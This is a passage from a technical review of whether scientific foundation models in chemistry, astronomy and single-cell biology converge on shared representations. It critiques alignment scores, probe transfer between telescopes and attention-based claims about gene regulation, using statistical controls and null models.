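The models may also align because of a simple shared variable. Averaging over atoms prevents a vector from growing in proportion to the number of atoms, but the average still reflects the proportion of each element. In QM9, these proportions are related to molecular size and to the number of rings and double bonds. Results for general-purpose language models suggest that such variables may matter. When given SMILES strings, these models aligned strongly with specialised chemistry models that read SMILES, and they aligned with interatomic potentials about as well as the specialised models did. When given lists of atomic coordinates instead, their representations were close to noise. String length and letter counts could produce the alignment on SMILES even if the language models had learned no chemistry, though they may have learned some from the internet.

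The restricted shuffle described above would test this. QM9 contains many sets of molecules with the same formula, so one could shuffle only within those sets and recompute CKNNA. Any similarity above the shuffled scores would have to come from something other than composition, such as bond arrangement. The same test on OMat24 would need a sample chosen to include several structures per formula, because a random 50,000 out of more than 118 million may contain few structures that share one.

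### Potentials compared atom by atom

A study of interatomic potentials alone found global agreement with little local agreement, the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) compared seven potentials on 282,847 atoms from 27,136 crystal structures. It described each atom by its cosine similarity to 100 anchor atoms, which puts models of different widths into a common coordinate system. The global Procrustes score was above 0.86 among three sizes of MACE, a widely used potential. But neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models, and near zero between Orb V3 and the equivariant models, whose architecture guarantees that their outputs rotate with the structure.

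In *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, an announcement from the researchers' university, Kakar presents the result as support for the Platonic hypothesis. The low neighbour scores count against that reading, since representations with the same global geometry should have the same neighbours. But the low scores may come partly from the anchors. Neighbour overlap was significantly higher in the original representations, so converting them to 100 anchor similarities evidently discarded some local structure. Crystals also contain many atoms in nearly identical surroundings, and tiny numerical differences could decide which of these count as an atom's nearest neighbours.

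Width can't explain the high global scores, because there were thousands of times as many atoms as anchors. But a shared variable could, since every potential receives the element of each atom as an input, and Li and Walsh's maps show that atoms cluster by element and by group of the periodic table. As a control, Li and Walsh passed the same atoms through a MACE model with random weights, and its map showed no discernible chemical structure. This rules out the anchor method as the source of the clusters, but it doesn't show that the trained models agree on anything beyond the chemistry of the elements.

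One of Li and Walsh's comparisons does hold composition constant. Titanium dioxide can form several crystal structures, and they computed the difference between each model's vectors for two of them. If the models represented the difference between the two structures in the same way, these difference vectors would point in similar directions, but their cosine similarities with the largest MACE model's vector were only 0.14 to 0.47. When Li and Walsh compared the models' vectors for a whole material, a sodium oxide with three other metals, the similarities were 0.79 to 0.87 for five of the six other models and 0.54 for the sixth. Agreement was much weaker when composition could not contribute to it. Li and Walsh attribute this to averaging over atoms, which smooths out the small distortions that distinguish such structures. However, one pair of crystals is a very small sample, and the cosines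 expected by chance could be well above zero if the differences vary along few directions.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, fitted a linear map from one model's features to another's instead of using a similarity score, and measured the error on 1,000 held-out atoms. Across four potentials, including UMA and a version of MACE, the average error was 0.66. When they fitted a separate map in the neighbourhood of each atom, the average fell to 0.37. They conclude that each model encodes chemistry in a distinct way.

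Chorna and colleagues scaled each model's features to a total variance of 1, so squaring one of these errors gives the share of variance that the map fails to predict. An error of 0.66 means that a linear map misses roughly 44% of the variance, while the local maps miss about 14%. The models therefore share a good deal of information but are far from interchangeable. A shared variable such as the element could account for much of what the maps recover, as it could for a high CKA.

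Averaging over atoms may make models look more alike than they are. When Chorna and colleagues added statistics to the average, up to the eighth order, to describe how features vary among a structure's atoms, the errors rose to 0.87 for a single map and 0.83 for local maps. Some of the increase may come from the fitting itself, because the longer descriptors have up to 4,096 numbers and the dataset had fewer than 10,000 structures. Edamadaka and colleagues used plain averages, so their scores would not reflect differences between models in how features vary among atoms.

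The same study also raises doubts about the finding that training data matter more than architecture. Four MACE models trained separately on different datasets had an average error of 0.31, or about 10% of the variance. The four potentials with an average error of 0.66 differed in both architecture and data. If changing the data alone has such a small effect, architecture probably contributes much of the rest. However, the two studies used different measures. A linear map can succeed even if the models weight the same information very differently, which would change the neighbourhoods. Comparing several architectures trained on one dataset, with both measures, would help explain the disagreement.

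### One molecule, many strings

If a model represented only the molecule, rewriting the input in an equivalent form would not change the model's representation. This is easy to test with SMILES, because the same molecule has many valid strings. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on the starting atom. Software can pick one standard, or canonical, string for each molecule, and many chemical language models learn only from these.

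In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested MolFormer, one of the 59 models. They took 20,000 canonical strings and generated up to five alternative strings for each molecule. They also made invalid strings by introducing errors, such as a missing parenthesis or an atom with too many bonds. They compared the internal activations using sparse autoencoders at five layers. Rewriting a molecule as a different valid string changed the representation more than making the string invalid.

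Many of the features that changed most in the early layers tracked the position of a symbol in the string. In later layers, most of the strongly affected features did not track position, and Kenneth and colleagues suggest that the early disruption spreads through the network. A fairer comparison with invalid strings would match the number of changed symbols, because an alternative string can rearrange every symbol, while the invalid strings contained only one, two or four errors. The result still shows that MolFormer's representation depends on how the molecule is written as well as on the molecule itself.

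Edamadaka and colleagues gave the SMILES models only canonical strings. The canonical string is a fixed function of the molecule, so features of the string, such as its length or first symbol, can correlate with features of the three-dimensional structure. These correlations may explain some of the alignment between MolFormer and the interatomic potentials. To check, one could replace each canonical string with a random valid string for the same molecule and recompute the alignment. A large drop would mean that much of the alignment depended on using canonical strings. If the alignment stayed the same, composition could still explain it, because every valid string for a molecule contains the same atoms.

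## Galaxy images: does shared geometry mean shared physics?

Two chemistry models can get a high similarity score just because both encode composition, and the score doesn't show whether a predictor built on one representation would work on the other. Astronomers can test this directly, because several telescopes observe the same galaxies and catalogues list the galaxies' physical properties. They can first check whether a model arranges the galaxies the same way for images from two telescopes. They can then fit a probe to predict the catalogued properties from one telescope's representations and apply it to the other's.

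The reference images come from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a visible-light camera on an 8.2-metre telescope. Many of the same galaxies also appear in visible-light images from the ground-based Legacy Surveys, infrared images from the space telescope JWST, and spectra from DESI, an instrument that measures how a galaxy's light is spread over wavelengths.

The main properties are redshift, stellar mass and specific star-formation rate. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, so it increases with distance. The specific star-formation rate is the rate at which a galaxy forms stars, divided by the mass of its existing stars. *COSMOS2025* (2026) describes how astronomers estimated these properties for one well-studied patch of sky by fitting template galaxies to brightness measurements in 37 wavelength bands. The estimates don't depend on any foundation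 model, but they depend partly on the same light as the images, because JWST supplied some of the 37 bands. A probe could therefore predict these estimates fairly well by recovering little more than a galaxy's colours.

### Neighbours and probe performance

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell and colleagues tested eleven families of models with up to 28 billion parameters. Only two families trained substantially on astronomical data, AstroPT on galaxy images and Specformer on spectra. The others trained mainly on everyday images, video or text. They fitted linear probes to the models' frozen representations of 45,000 galaxies. For stellar mass, R² (the share of variance explained) ranged from 0.43 to 0.56 with HSC images and from 0.58 to 0.81 with JWST images. Larger models tended to do better, and models that did well on one telescope's images also did well on the other's. A single axis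 accounted for 87% of the variance in the models' six probe scores, which suggests that the models differ mostly in general quality.

The team then measured similarity with CKA and with the overlap of each galaxy's ten nearest neighbours, calibrating both against shuffled galaxies as in the work on language and vision. Neighbour overlap increased with probe performance in three settings: between successive model sizes in one family, between one model's representations of two surveys, and between models of different design. CKA did not increase with probe performance, apart from a borderline result for spectra. Borrell and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry, as the Aristotelian hypothesis predicts.

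One family, DINOv3, did not fit the trend. Overlap increased from one model size to the next in 51 of 69 cases for the other families but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3, and the team left DINOv3 out of the tests against probe performance. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the smaller DINOv3 models learned by imitating the largest one, and the bigger they were, the more they resembled it and the less they resembled other models. But the team decided on the exclusion after seeing the result, so the trend holds for most families rather than for foundation models in general. The rank correlations of about 0.7 within families are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 16 pairs of models across nine families and do not control for family, although the comparison between surveys does.

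Borrell and colleagues rely most on the match between HSC images and DESI spectra. They argue that images and spectra share essentially no low-level statistics, so only physical content can align them. However, one can calculate a galaxy's colour from its spectrum by adding up the light in two bands, so the two share at least colour. The overlap was also small, between 0.5% and 1.4%. An overlap of 1% means one shared neighbour for every ten galaxies, which is nearly twenty times the chance level, but most of each galaxy's neighbours still differ.

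### How a brightness limit links mass and redshift

The weights of a linear probe form a vector, and the cosine between two such vectors measures whether a model encodes two properties along similar directions. Borrell and colleagues report that the directions for redshift, mass and star formation are related in ways that are consistent across models and match known astrophysics. They attribute the link between mass and redshift mainly to how surveys select galaxies.

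This selection effect follows from the inverse-square law. A galaxy of luminosity L at distance D has an apparent brightness of L/(4πD²). If a survey detects only galaxies brighter than F, its sample contains only those with

L > 4πD²F

Doubling a galaxy's distance quadruples the minimum luminosity it needs to be in the sample. If mass is roughly proportional to luminosity, the minimum mass also quadruples, so mass and redshift are correlated in the sample even if galaxies have the same range of masses at every distance. Astronomers call this Malmquist bias, and it affects all average properties of galaxies, according to the handbook *Studying distant galaxies* (2017). The catalogue behind the probes is about 80% complete down to 10⁷ solar masses at redshift 0.2, but only down to 10⁹ at redshift 10. Borrell and colleagues added another brightness limit by requiring a signal at least 25 times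 the noise in one band from each telescope.

Selection can also link mass to star formation. Star-forming galaxies are bright for their mass, so a survey can detect them at masses where it misses galaxies that form few stars. Star-forming galaxies are therefore overrepresented among the low-mass galaxies in a distant sample. This strengthens the negative correlation between mass and star formation, which also has physical causes.

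Spectroscopic surveys add another selection effect, because astronomers choose which galaxies to observe. Nigoche-Netro, Lagos and colleagues (2026), in *The "Fork" Geometry in the DESI Main Survey DR1*, examined a fork in the plot of DESI galaxies by redshift and luminosity. They conclude that the fork probably reflects both a real division between star-forming and quiet galaxies and the boundaries of DESI's separate target lists, such as luminous red galaxies at redshifts of about 0.4 to 1.1. A map of a model's representations of DESI spectra could show a similar fork, and part of the gap between its branches would come from the target lists.

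The standard remedy is a volume-limited sample, which keeps only the galaxies in a chosen redshift range that the survey would have detected anywhere in that range (*Physical properties of galaxies and their evolution*, 2008). Borrell and colleagues do not report probe directions for such a sample. If the link between the mass and redshift directions disappeared there, selection would be the likely cause of the original link.

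A later result seems to contradict the explanation from selection. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the outputs of 22 models into one representation. They whitened each model's output, which makes its features uncorrelated and equal in variance, then joined the outputs and kept 1,024 leading directions. With HSC images, the cosine between the redshift and mass directions was negative for all 22 individual models, though selection should make it positive, and was positive only for the combined representation. Smith and Sourav suggest that combining the models creates a more physically consistent set of coordinates.

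A simpler explanation is that the cosine between two probes' weights can differ from the correlation between their predictions. Suppose a representation has two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Let the weights be (1, −0.2) for redshift and (−0.2, 1) for mass. The cosine between the weights is −0.4/1.04 = −0.38, but the predictions have a covariance of 0.432 and a variance of 0.72 each, so their correlation is +0.6. The two numbers agree in general only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The combined representation very nearly meets these conditions, since its columns are uncorrelated and the probes standardise them. Its positive cosine is therefore roughly the correlation between predicted redshift and predicted mass, which selection would make positive. To check this, one could whiten a single model's representation and refit its probes. If the cosine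 became positive, whitening would explain the change of sign without any need to combine models.

### A null that includes the search over layers

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) has several authors in common with *The Platonic Universe* and uses the same matched galaxies. It examines every available layer of 36 models. For each model, it compares representations of HSC images with representations of DESI spectra, Legacy Survey images and JWST images. For 31 of the models, it also uses COSMOS-Web, a larger set of JWST images, for a total of 3 × 36 + 31 = 139 comparisons.

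Duraphe and colleagues repeated the search over layers in each of 9,999 shuffles, as Gröger and colleagues recommend. They compared the highest real overlap of 20 nearest neighbours with the highest in each shuffle. All 139 comparisons were significant after a correction for multiple testing. The correction multiplied the smallest p-value by 175, the number of comparisons in the original analysis. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0001, or 0.0175 after correction. With 999 shuffles, the corrected value would have been at least 0.175, and no comparison could have passed.

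Average overlap stayed about the same from the first quarter of the layers to the last on COSMOS-Web, and it fell on the other three datasets. Larger models did not reach a higher maximum overlap once the analysis accounted for each model's width and family. These findings are compatible with those of Borrell and colleagues, who related overlap to probe performance rather than model size, but they provide little evidence that scale alone makes models converge.

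### What the shared neighbourhoods do not depend on

Duraphe and colleagues also altered the final-layer representations of the COSMOS-Web galaxies and measured how much similarity remained between the HSC and JWST versions.

| Change to the representations | Neighbour overlap remaining | CKA remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle which galaxies correspond | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Replace both with Gaussian noise of the same size | 0.02% | 10% |
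| Project onto 32 random directions | 51% | 81% |
| Project onto 64 random directions | 71% | 91% |
| Remove the first five principal components | 128% | 37% |
| Regress out magnitude, colour and redshift | 97% | 71% |

The neighbour overlap vanished under both of the first two changes, so neither the number of galaxies nor the width of the representations can explain it. CKA behaved differently because Gaussian noise varies equally along all its directions, which gives CKA a high chance level. The real representations must vary along far fewer directions, because almost no CKA remained after they were shuffled. If CKA was about 0.4 before the shuffle, a typical value in Borrell and colleagues' comparison of JWST and HSC, then the formula for the chance level implies a participation ratio of only about 14.

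Random projections roughly preserve distances, as discussed for Evo 2, but projecting onto 32 directions still gives a typical error of 25% in each squared distance. A galaxy's nearest neighbours often lie at very similar distances, so such errors can easily change which ones count as nearest. Half the overlap still remained after projection, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a few special coordinates.

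Removing the first five principal components cut CKA by almost two-thirds, because high-variance directions dominate it, but raised neighbour overlap by 28%. The leading components may carry differences between the telescopes, such as how bright or red a galaxy appears in each set of filters. If a high-variance direction orders the galaxies differently in the two surveys, it separates galaxies in one survey that are neighbours in the other.

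The regression removed everything that a linear function of magnitude (apparent brightness), colour and redshift could predict, and 97% of the neighbour overlap remained. Linear effects of brightness and colour therefore explain little of the overlap, though nonlinear effects could still contribute. The same is true of redshift, even though it is one of the physical properties that the models supposedly agree on.

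Borrell and colleagues obtained a similar result when they removed the three probe directions from both representations in 21 pairs of models. Neighbour overlap fell by 7% on average and CKA by 21%. They call this causal evidence that physical content contributes to alignment, but 93% of the overlap did not depend on those directions. In their control, removing three random directions raised the overlap by 7%, with a range of 2% to 12%, which is as large as the main effect but in the opposite direction. Removing three random directions out of 640 or more should hardly change which galaxies are neighbours, so this control needs to be checked before it can support a causal claim.

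The neighbourhoods must then depend largely on something else. In images, it could be a galaxy's shape and size, its orientation on the sky or other objects in the frame. Two telescopes record the same orientation and the same nearby objects, and ordinary vision models are usually sensitive to both. Rotating each image from one survey by a random angle before computing its representation would show how much of the overlap comes from orientation. Spectra contain no orientation, so this explanation can't apply to them, and their overlap was much lower.

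### Carrying a probe from one telescope to another

Duraphe and colleagues distinguish geometric alignment, in which two representations arrange the same objects alike, from scientific alignment, in which the same predictor of a physical quantity works on both. They first tested whether geometry can identify a useful layer. They compared choosing the layer that best matched images of the same galaxy across surveys, without physical labels, with choosing the layer at which a transferred probe best predicted a property. On held-out galaxies, the geometric choice did worse in all eight combinations of property and transfer direction.

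Unsurprisingly, layers chosen using labels predicted those labels better than layers chosen by geometry, but some of the differences were very large. The average loss in R² from choosing by geometry ranged from 0.06, for colour from HSC to the Legacy Survey, to 3.62, for size from HSC to JWST. Because R² cannot exceed 1, the average R² for layers chosen by geometry must have been −2.6 or lower in the second case.

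The main test uses each model's final representation of 45,000 COSMOS-Web galaxies, which avoids having to choose a layer. Duraphe and colleagues divided the sky into ten strips and left buffer strips between the training and test galaxies, so that galaxies in the same cluster, which have nearly the same redshift, would not appear in both sets. They fitted a redshift probe to the representations of one telescope's images and applied it unchanged to those of the other's. All 31 models had significant neighbour overlap between the two telescopes. Probes tested on the same telescope they were fitted to had an average R² of 0.503. When they were applied to the other telescope, every R² was negative, with a median of −1.43 and a mean of −2.98.

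R² compares the errors of the predictions ŷ with those of always predicting the average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The transferred probe's R² of −1.43 means that its total squared error is 2.43 times that of ignoring the images and always predicting the average, which would give an R² of 0.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen even if the neighbours agree perfectly. Suppose each galaxy has two independent characteristics, a and b, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a is its redshift. The model places the galaxy at (a, b) when given its HSC image, and at that point rotated by an angle θ around the origin when given its JWST image. Rotation preserves distances, so every galaxy keeps its neighbours, and both neighbour overlap and CKA are exactly 1.

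The HSC probe simply reads the first coordinate. In the JWST representation, that coordinate is a cos θ − b sin θ, and its average squared error as an estimate of a is

(1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ = 2 − 2 cos θ

so R² = 2 cos θ − 1. The probe does better than the average only if the rotation is less than 60 degrees. At 90 degrees it reads b instead of a, and R² is −1. At 180 degrees it puts the galaxies in reverse order, and R² is −3. Even a perfect similarity score therefore cannot guarantee that a probe will transfer.

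R² can be negative even if the direction has not changed. If all the transferred predictions are too high by c standard deviations of redshift, R² falls by c². An offset of 1.39 standard deviations would reduce an R² of 0.5 to −1.43, although the probe would still rank the galaxies as well as before. Predictions spread out about three times too widely would have the same effect. The correlation between predicted and true redshifts would help separate these cases, because it falls when the direction is wrong but is unaffected by an offset or a positive change of scale.

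### Is unchanged transfer too strict a test?

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Borrell and colleagues fitted new probes for each survey, so their scores measure how much information each representation contains. A model that preserves more detail from an image could well score higher on both the probes and neighbour overlap, even if the overlap depends mostly on details unrelated to redshift or mass. Duraphe and colleagues asked whether the two representations encode a property in the same way. They also found that neighbour overlap did not predict successful transfer for redshift, colour, magnitude, mass or star formation. This last finding is weak because, with only 31 models from about ten families, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial positive or negative relationship.

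We should expect some transfer to fail because the surveys differ. *From DES to KiDS* (2026), which covers searching for faint galaxies with models trained on another survey, lists differences in brightness calibration, pixel scale, blurring, depth, noise and instrumental artefacts. Even within HSC, *The Domain Adaptation problem in photometric redshift estimation* (2025) uses special methods to extend redshift estimates from one labelled field to the rest of the survey.

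The difference in filters alone could make a redshift probe trained on HSC images fail on JWST images. Many galaxies have a sharp drop in their spectra at wavelengths shorter than about 0.4 micrometres. At redshift 1, the drop appears at 0.8 micrometres, between two of the HSC filters, and makes the galaxy look red. The JWST images in Borrell and colleagues' COSMOS-Web data start at about 1.15 micrometres, so they don't capture the drop. There is no reason to expect a probe that estimates redshift from this reddening in HSC images to work on JWST colours, even if the model represents both images accurately.

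A probe can transfer between surveys when the surveys and the task are more favourable. Parker and colleagues trained a linear classifier of galaxy shapes on AION-1's representations of Legacy Survey images and applied it unchanged to HSC. It was 84% to 86% accurate there, compared with 84% to 87% on the original survey. But AION-1 had trained on images from both surveys, whose filters are similar. A classifier also tolerates offsets better, because its answer is correct as long as the right class scores highest. Smith and Sourav report good results on surveys they had left out when fitting their combined representation, but they trained new probes on each of those surveys, so their result shows that the information survives without showing that the same probe would work across surveys.

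Unchanged transfer is therefore too strict a test of whether two representations contain the same physical information. It is the right test for an astronomer who wants to use labels from one telescope on images from another without adjustment, and Duraphe and colleagues limit their conclusion to that use. They say an adapter or a nonlinear probe might succeed.

An intermediate test would show more directly whether the shared geometry is useful for physics. One could take galaxies that both telescopes have observed and, without using physical labels, fit the shift, scaling and rotation that best map the JWST representations onto the HSC ones, then apply the HSC redshift probe. In the two-dimensional example, this would restore the probe's full accuracy. Duraphe and colleagues fitted a common 64-dimensional space to HSC images and DESI spectra without using labels. In that space, the matching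 galaxy ranked much higher than chance, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.038 compared with roughly 0.002 for random ordering. But the experiment included no physical property to predict, so it cannot show whether alignment would restore a probe's accuracy.

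## Gene regulation in single-cell models

Much gene regulation works through transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Biologists know only a fraction of the links between these factors and their targets, and the links differ between cell types, so a model that had learned them from data would be useful. Biologists can test claims about gene regulation by reducing one gene's activity in living cells and measuring which other genes change.

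scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity, or expression, in millions of single cells. They treat a cell as a list of genes, much as a language model treats a sentence as a list of words. In each layer, attention weights set how much each gene's vector takes from every other gene's vector. A layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, called heads, and the 316-million-parameter version of Geneformer has 18 layers of 18 heads. If gene A's vector draws heavily on gene B's, it is tempting to conclude that B regulates A. According to Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, the developers of both models present networks read from attention as a key application, and later studies relied on such networks without rigorous checks.

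The obvious confound is co-expression, the tendency of two genes' expression to rise and fall together across cells. A transcription factor and its target are often co-expressed, but so are two targets of the same factor, even when neither regulates the other. Mixing cell types also produces co-expression, because all the genes typical of T cells correlate in a blood sample. Differences between samples have the same effect. In data on immune cells from 21 donors, Kendiukhov found that balancing the donors changed 55% of the correlations between factors and possible targets by more than half their value, and reversed the sign of 17%. All these correlations, whatever their cause, help a model that learns to predict some genes from others.

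### Attention against simpler predictors

Kendiukhov tested Geneformer's attention against data from an experiment that knocked down genes one at a time in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. For each knocked-down gene, the test ranks about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with it, then checks whether the genes whose expression changed rank high. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed gene ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

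Across 280 knockdowns, attention in layer 13 scored 0.704, and ranking genes by plain correlation with the knocked-down gene scored 0.703. Kendiukhov had already chosen layer 13 using brain data, so a search over layers did not bias this comparison. Layer 15 scored higher, at 0.743. In an experiment that activated genes instead of suppressing them, however, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 compared with 0.65). A supplementary analysis gives attention a lead of 0.060 in the K562 knockdowns, which is hard to reconcile with the near-tie in layer 13.

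All of these scores are well below that of a much simpler predictor, which ranks genes by the variance of their expression. It scored 0.881 on 151 knockdowns, where correlation scored 0.696, and 0.887 on a larger set of 269. The ranking is the same for every knockdown, so it contains no information about which gene was suppressed. It probably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and because changes are easier to detect in genes with plenty of measurable activity. A benchmark on which this ranking does so well is a poor test of whether a model has learned specific regulatory links.

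Kendiukhov therefore tested whether attention adds anything to gene-level features. A logistic regression on each gene's mean expression, variance and dropout rate (the share of cells in which the gene goes undetected) scored 0.895 on held-out knockdowns. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. Results were similar with decision trees and when the test also held out the responding genes. The confidence interval for the change from adding attention is narrow (−0.001 to 0.000) and comes from resampling whole knockdowns. This is better evidence than the 559,720 gene pairs that Kendiukhov says give ample statistical power, because those pairs come from only 280 knockdowns and about 2,000 responding genes and so are far from independent.

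Even so, the test could easily miss useful information about direct regulation. Only 14 of the 280 knocked-down genes are transcription factors. Suppose that they account for 5% of all the changed genes and that a fifth of those are direct targets. Direct targets then make up 1% of the changed genes. In the gene-level model, a changed gene outranks 89.5% of unchanged genes on average, so moving every direct target to the top would raise the AUROC by only

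0.01 × (1 − 0.895) ≈ 0.001

A partly correct ranking of the direct targets would add even less. Kendiukhov also found no improvement for the 14 transcription factors alone, but that is a small sample. The result is therefore strong evidence that attention does not help predict which genes respond to a knockdown, but weaker evidence that attention contains no information about regulation.

### Residualisation, matching and degree

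TRRUST, a database of links between transcription factors and their targets drawn from published experiments, allows a more direct test. Geneformer's attention scores identified these links in K562 cells with an AUROC of 0.66. Kendiukhov then residualised the scores, removing the part that could be predicted from statistics of the genes' expression. The model used for these predictions was fitted to other pairs so that overfitting could not remove real signal. The AUROC fell to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of the signal above chance. The AUROC for correlation scores fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

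A second analysis gave nearly the opposite result. When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes instead, attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST links. Co-expression therefore explains very little of this signal, despite the paper's title. Most of it seems to come from properties of individual genes, such as how strongly they are expressed, which Kendiukhov accepts are the dominant confound. For instance, the known links may involve mainly well-studied, active genes, and attention to such genes may be high whatever they are paired with.

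Propensity matching also controls for this confound. A logistic regression uses each gene's mean, variance and dropout to estimate how likely it is to be among those that change. Each gene that did change is then compared with five unchanged genes that had a similar estimated probability. Among these matched genes, attention's AUROC for knockdown targets was 0.609, but adding attention to the gene-level features still did not improve prediction. If the matching had been perfect, the gene-level features would have had no predictive value, and adding attention should have helped. The matching was therefore probably imperfect, and much of the 0.609 may reflect remaining differences in those features.

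A factor's degree, meaning its number of known targets, can also inflate a score. In one of Kendiukhov's evaluations, 18 of the 61 known links belonged to a single factor, GATA1. A method that gave GATA1 a high score with every gene would do well there without identifying any particular target. A degree-preserving null swaps links at random but keeps each factor's number of targets and each target's number of regulators. In that evaluation, correlation scores had an AUROC of 0.76 on the real links and 0.69 on the swapped ones, so most of the apparent success came from degree. For attention in K562 cells, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.63 (p = 0.023).

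### Removing attention heads

To see whether the Geneformer heads that best recovered TRRUST links mattered for the knockdown test, Kendiukhov also ablated them, setting their output to zero. Ablating the top 5, 10 or 20 heads left the AUROC at 0.703 or 0.704, and ablating the top 50 of the 324 heads lowered it only to 0.701. Ablating 20 randomly chosen heads as a control lowered it to 0.697, a small but highly significant drop, which suggests that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than ordinary ones.

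However, the random control was inconsistent, since removing 20 random heads had a significant effect but removing 50 did not. The effect therefore seems to depend on which heads are drawn, and estimating it would require many draws of each size.

The position of the heads offers another explanation. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score for layer 13, which suggests that the test read its attention weights there. Later steps in the network cannot affect those weights. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 gave exactly the baseline score, as did switching off the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, which come after the attention step in layer 13. Layers 13 to 17 recovered TRRUST links particularly well, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably in or after layer 13, while most randomly chosen heads come before it.

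In a related experiment, Kendiukhov kept the heads but made them attend equally to all genes. Doing this to the ten top-ranked heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as doing it to ten random heads. This shows that the top-ranked heads affect the output, but one would also expect this of heads close to the output. A better test would measure how ablation affects Geneformer's own predictions of gene expression, because every layer contributes to those.

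### Counter-evidence from retinal cells

Attention did much better in RPE1 cells, a line of human retinal cells, so the tie in K562 cells is not a general rule. Over more than 1,100 knockdowns, attention in layer 15 scored 0.747 and correlation scored 0.658. This experiment used 3,309 candidate genes instead of 2,000, but attention's lead grew to 0.168 when Kendiukhov used only the 2,000 most variable genes.

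Kendiukhov then applied the same controls to RPE1 cells.

| Test | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention after matching | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Attention on TRRUST links, before and after residualisation | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.53 |

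After matching, attention's lead over correlation nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.568 and 0.561. Residualisation removed about 88% of attention's signal on TRRUST links but raised correlation's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69, so gene-level differences had been hiding some of the information in the correlations. Kendiukhov concludes that attention beat correlation in RPE1 cells because attention is a better proxy for gene-level features.

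Another analysis ranked each transcription factor's documented targets against other genes, one factor at a time. In RPE1 cells, attention averaged 0.559 over 54 factors (standard deviation 0.25), about 1.7 standard errors above chance, so a weak signal is possible. Kendiukhov lists as a limitation that no experiment showed these tests could detect regulatory knowledge in a model known to have it.

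### From attention to geometry

A transformer could store regulatory knowledge in its gene vectors instead of its attention weights. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, averaged scGPT's vector for each gene over many immune cells and examined the directions of greatest variance. The second to fourth directions separated transcription factors from other genes. But after a regression removed pairwise co-expression, these directions no longer distinguished regulatory pairs from other pairs in any layer.

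The fifth to seventh directions kept a weak signal after the same regression. They distinguished a transcription factor's real targets from other genes with an AUROC of 0.602 in the first layer, but the signal weakened and was no longer significant in the last three layers. Because the signal is strongest in the first layer, most of it probably comes from the vector scGPT learned for each gene, which is the same for every cell. The regression controlled only for co-expression, not for the target gene's mean, variance and dropout, which mattered most in the study of attention.

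### A hierarchy of null models

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, by the same researcher, reports a much broader search. An AI system tested 141 hypotheses about the arrangement of genes in scGPT and Geneformer, using immune tissue and two lung datasets. Most of the hypotheses state that some geometric measure, such as the distance between two genes, helps identify regulatory pairs. The study compared the results with several null models:

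| Null | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values of each embedding feature | Which values belong to the same gene, and so all geometry |
| Label permutation | The embeddings and the number of regulatory links | Which pairs have links, including each factor's number of targets |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each gene's number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour graph | Which genes are neighbours, and so clusters and triangles |
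| Co-expression matching | The embeddings and the number of links among similarly co-expressed pairs | Any further relation between links and geometry |

The last null sorts pairs of genes into 25 groups by their co-expression and their number of neighbours in the graph. If a group contains 200 pairs and 30 have regulatory links, each shuffle assigns the 30 links at random within those 200 pairs. Diffusion distance, which measures how easily a random walk along neighbouring genes gets from one gene to another, improved AUROC by 0.017 over ordinary distance. Under this null, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

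The strictest audit takes the 95th percentile of the results under each null and requires the real result to exceed the highest of these percentiles. If the percentiles are 0.010, 0.018 and 0.031, an improvement of 0.025 exceeds the first two but fails the audit because it is below the third. The audit needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false claim passes only if it exceeds the percentile for every null, including the null that correctly explains it. The audit can still pass a false claim when several confounds together explain the result and no single null includes them all.

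About 27 of the 141 hypotheses beat the first null applied to them, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit. At least 15 hypotheses had improved AUROC by more than 0.03 before failing stricter controls. In the final audit, the average margin was +0.012 in immune tissue, −0.008 in the first lung dataset and −0.023 in the second. The study suggests either that immune cells have unusually distinct regulatory programmes or that the databases describe immune regulation more completely. If the second explanation is right, the difference between tissues would come from the databases rather than from scGPT.

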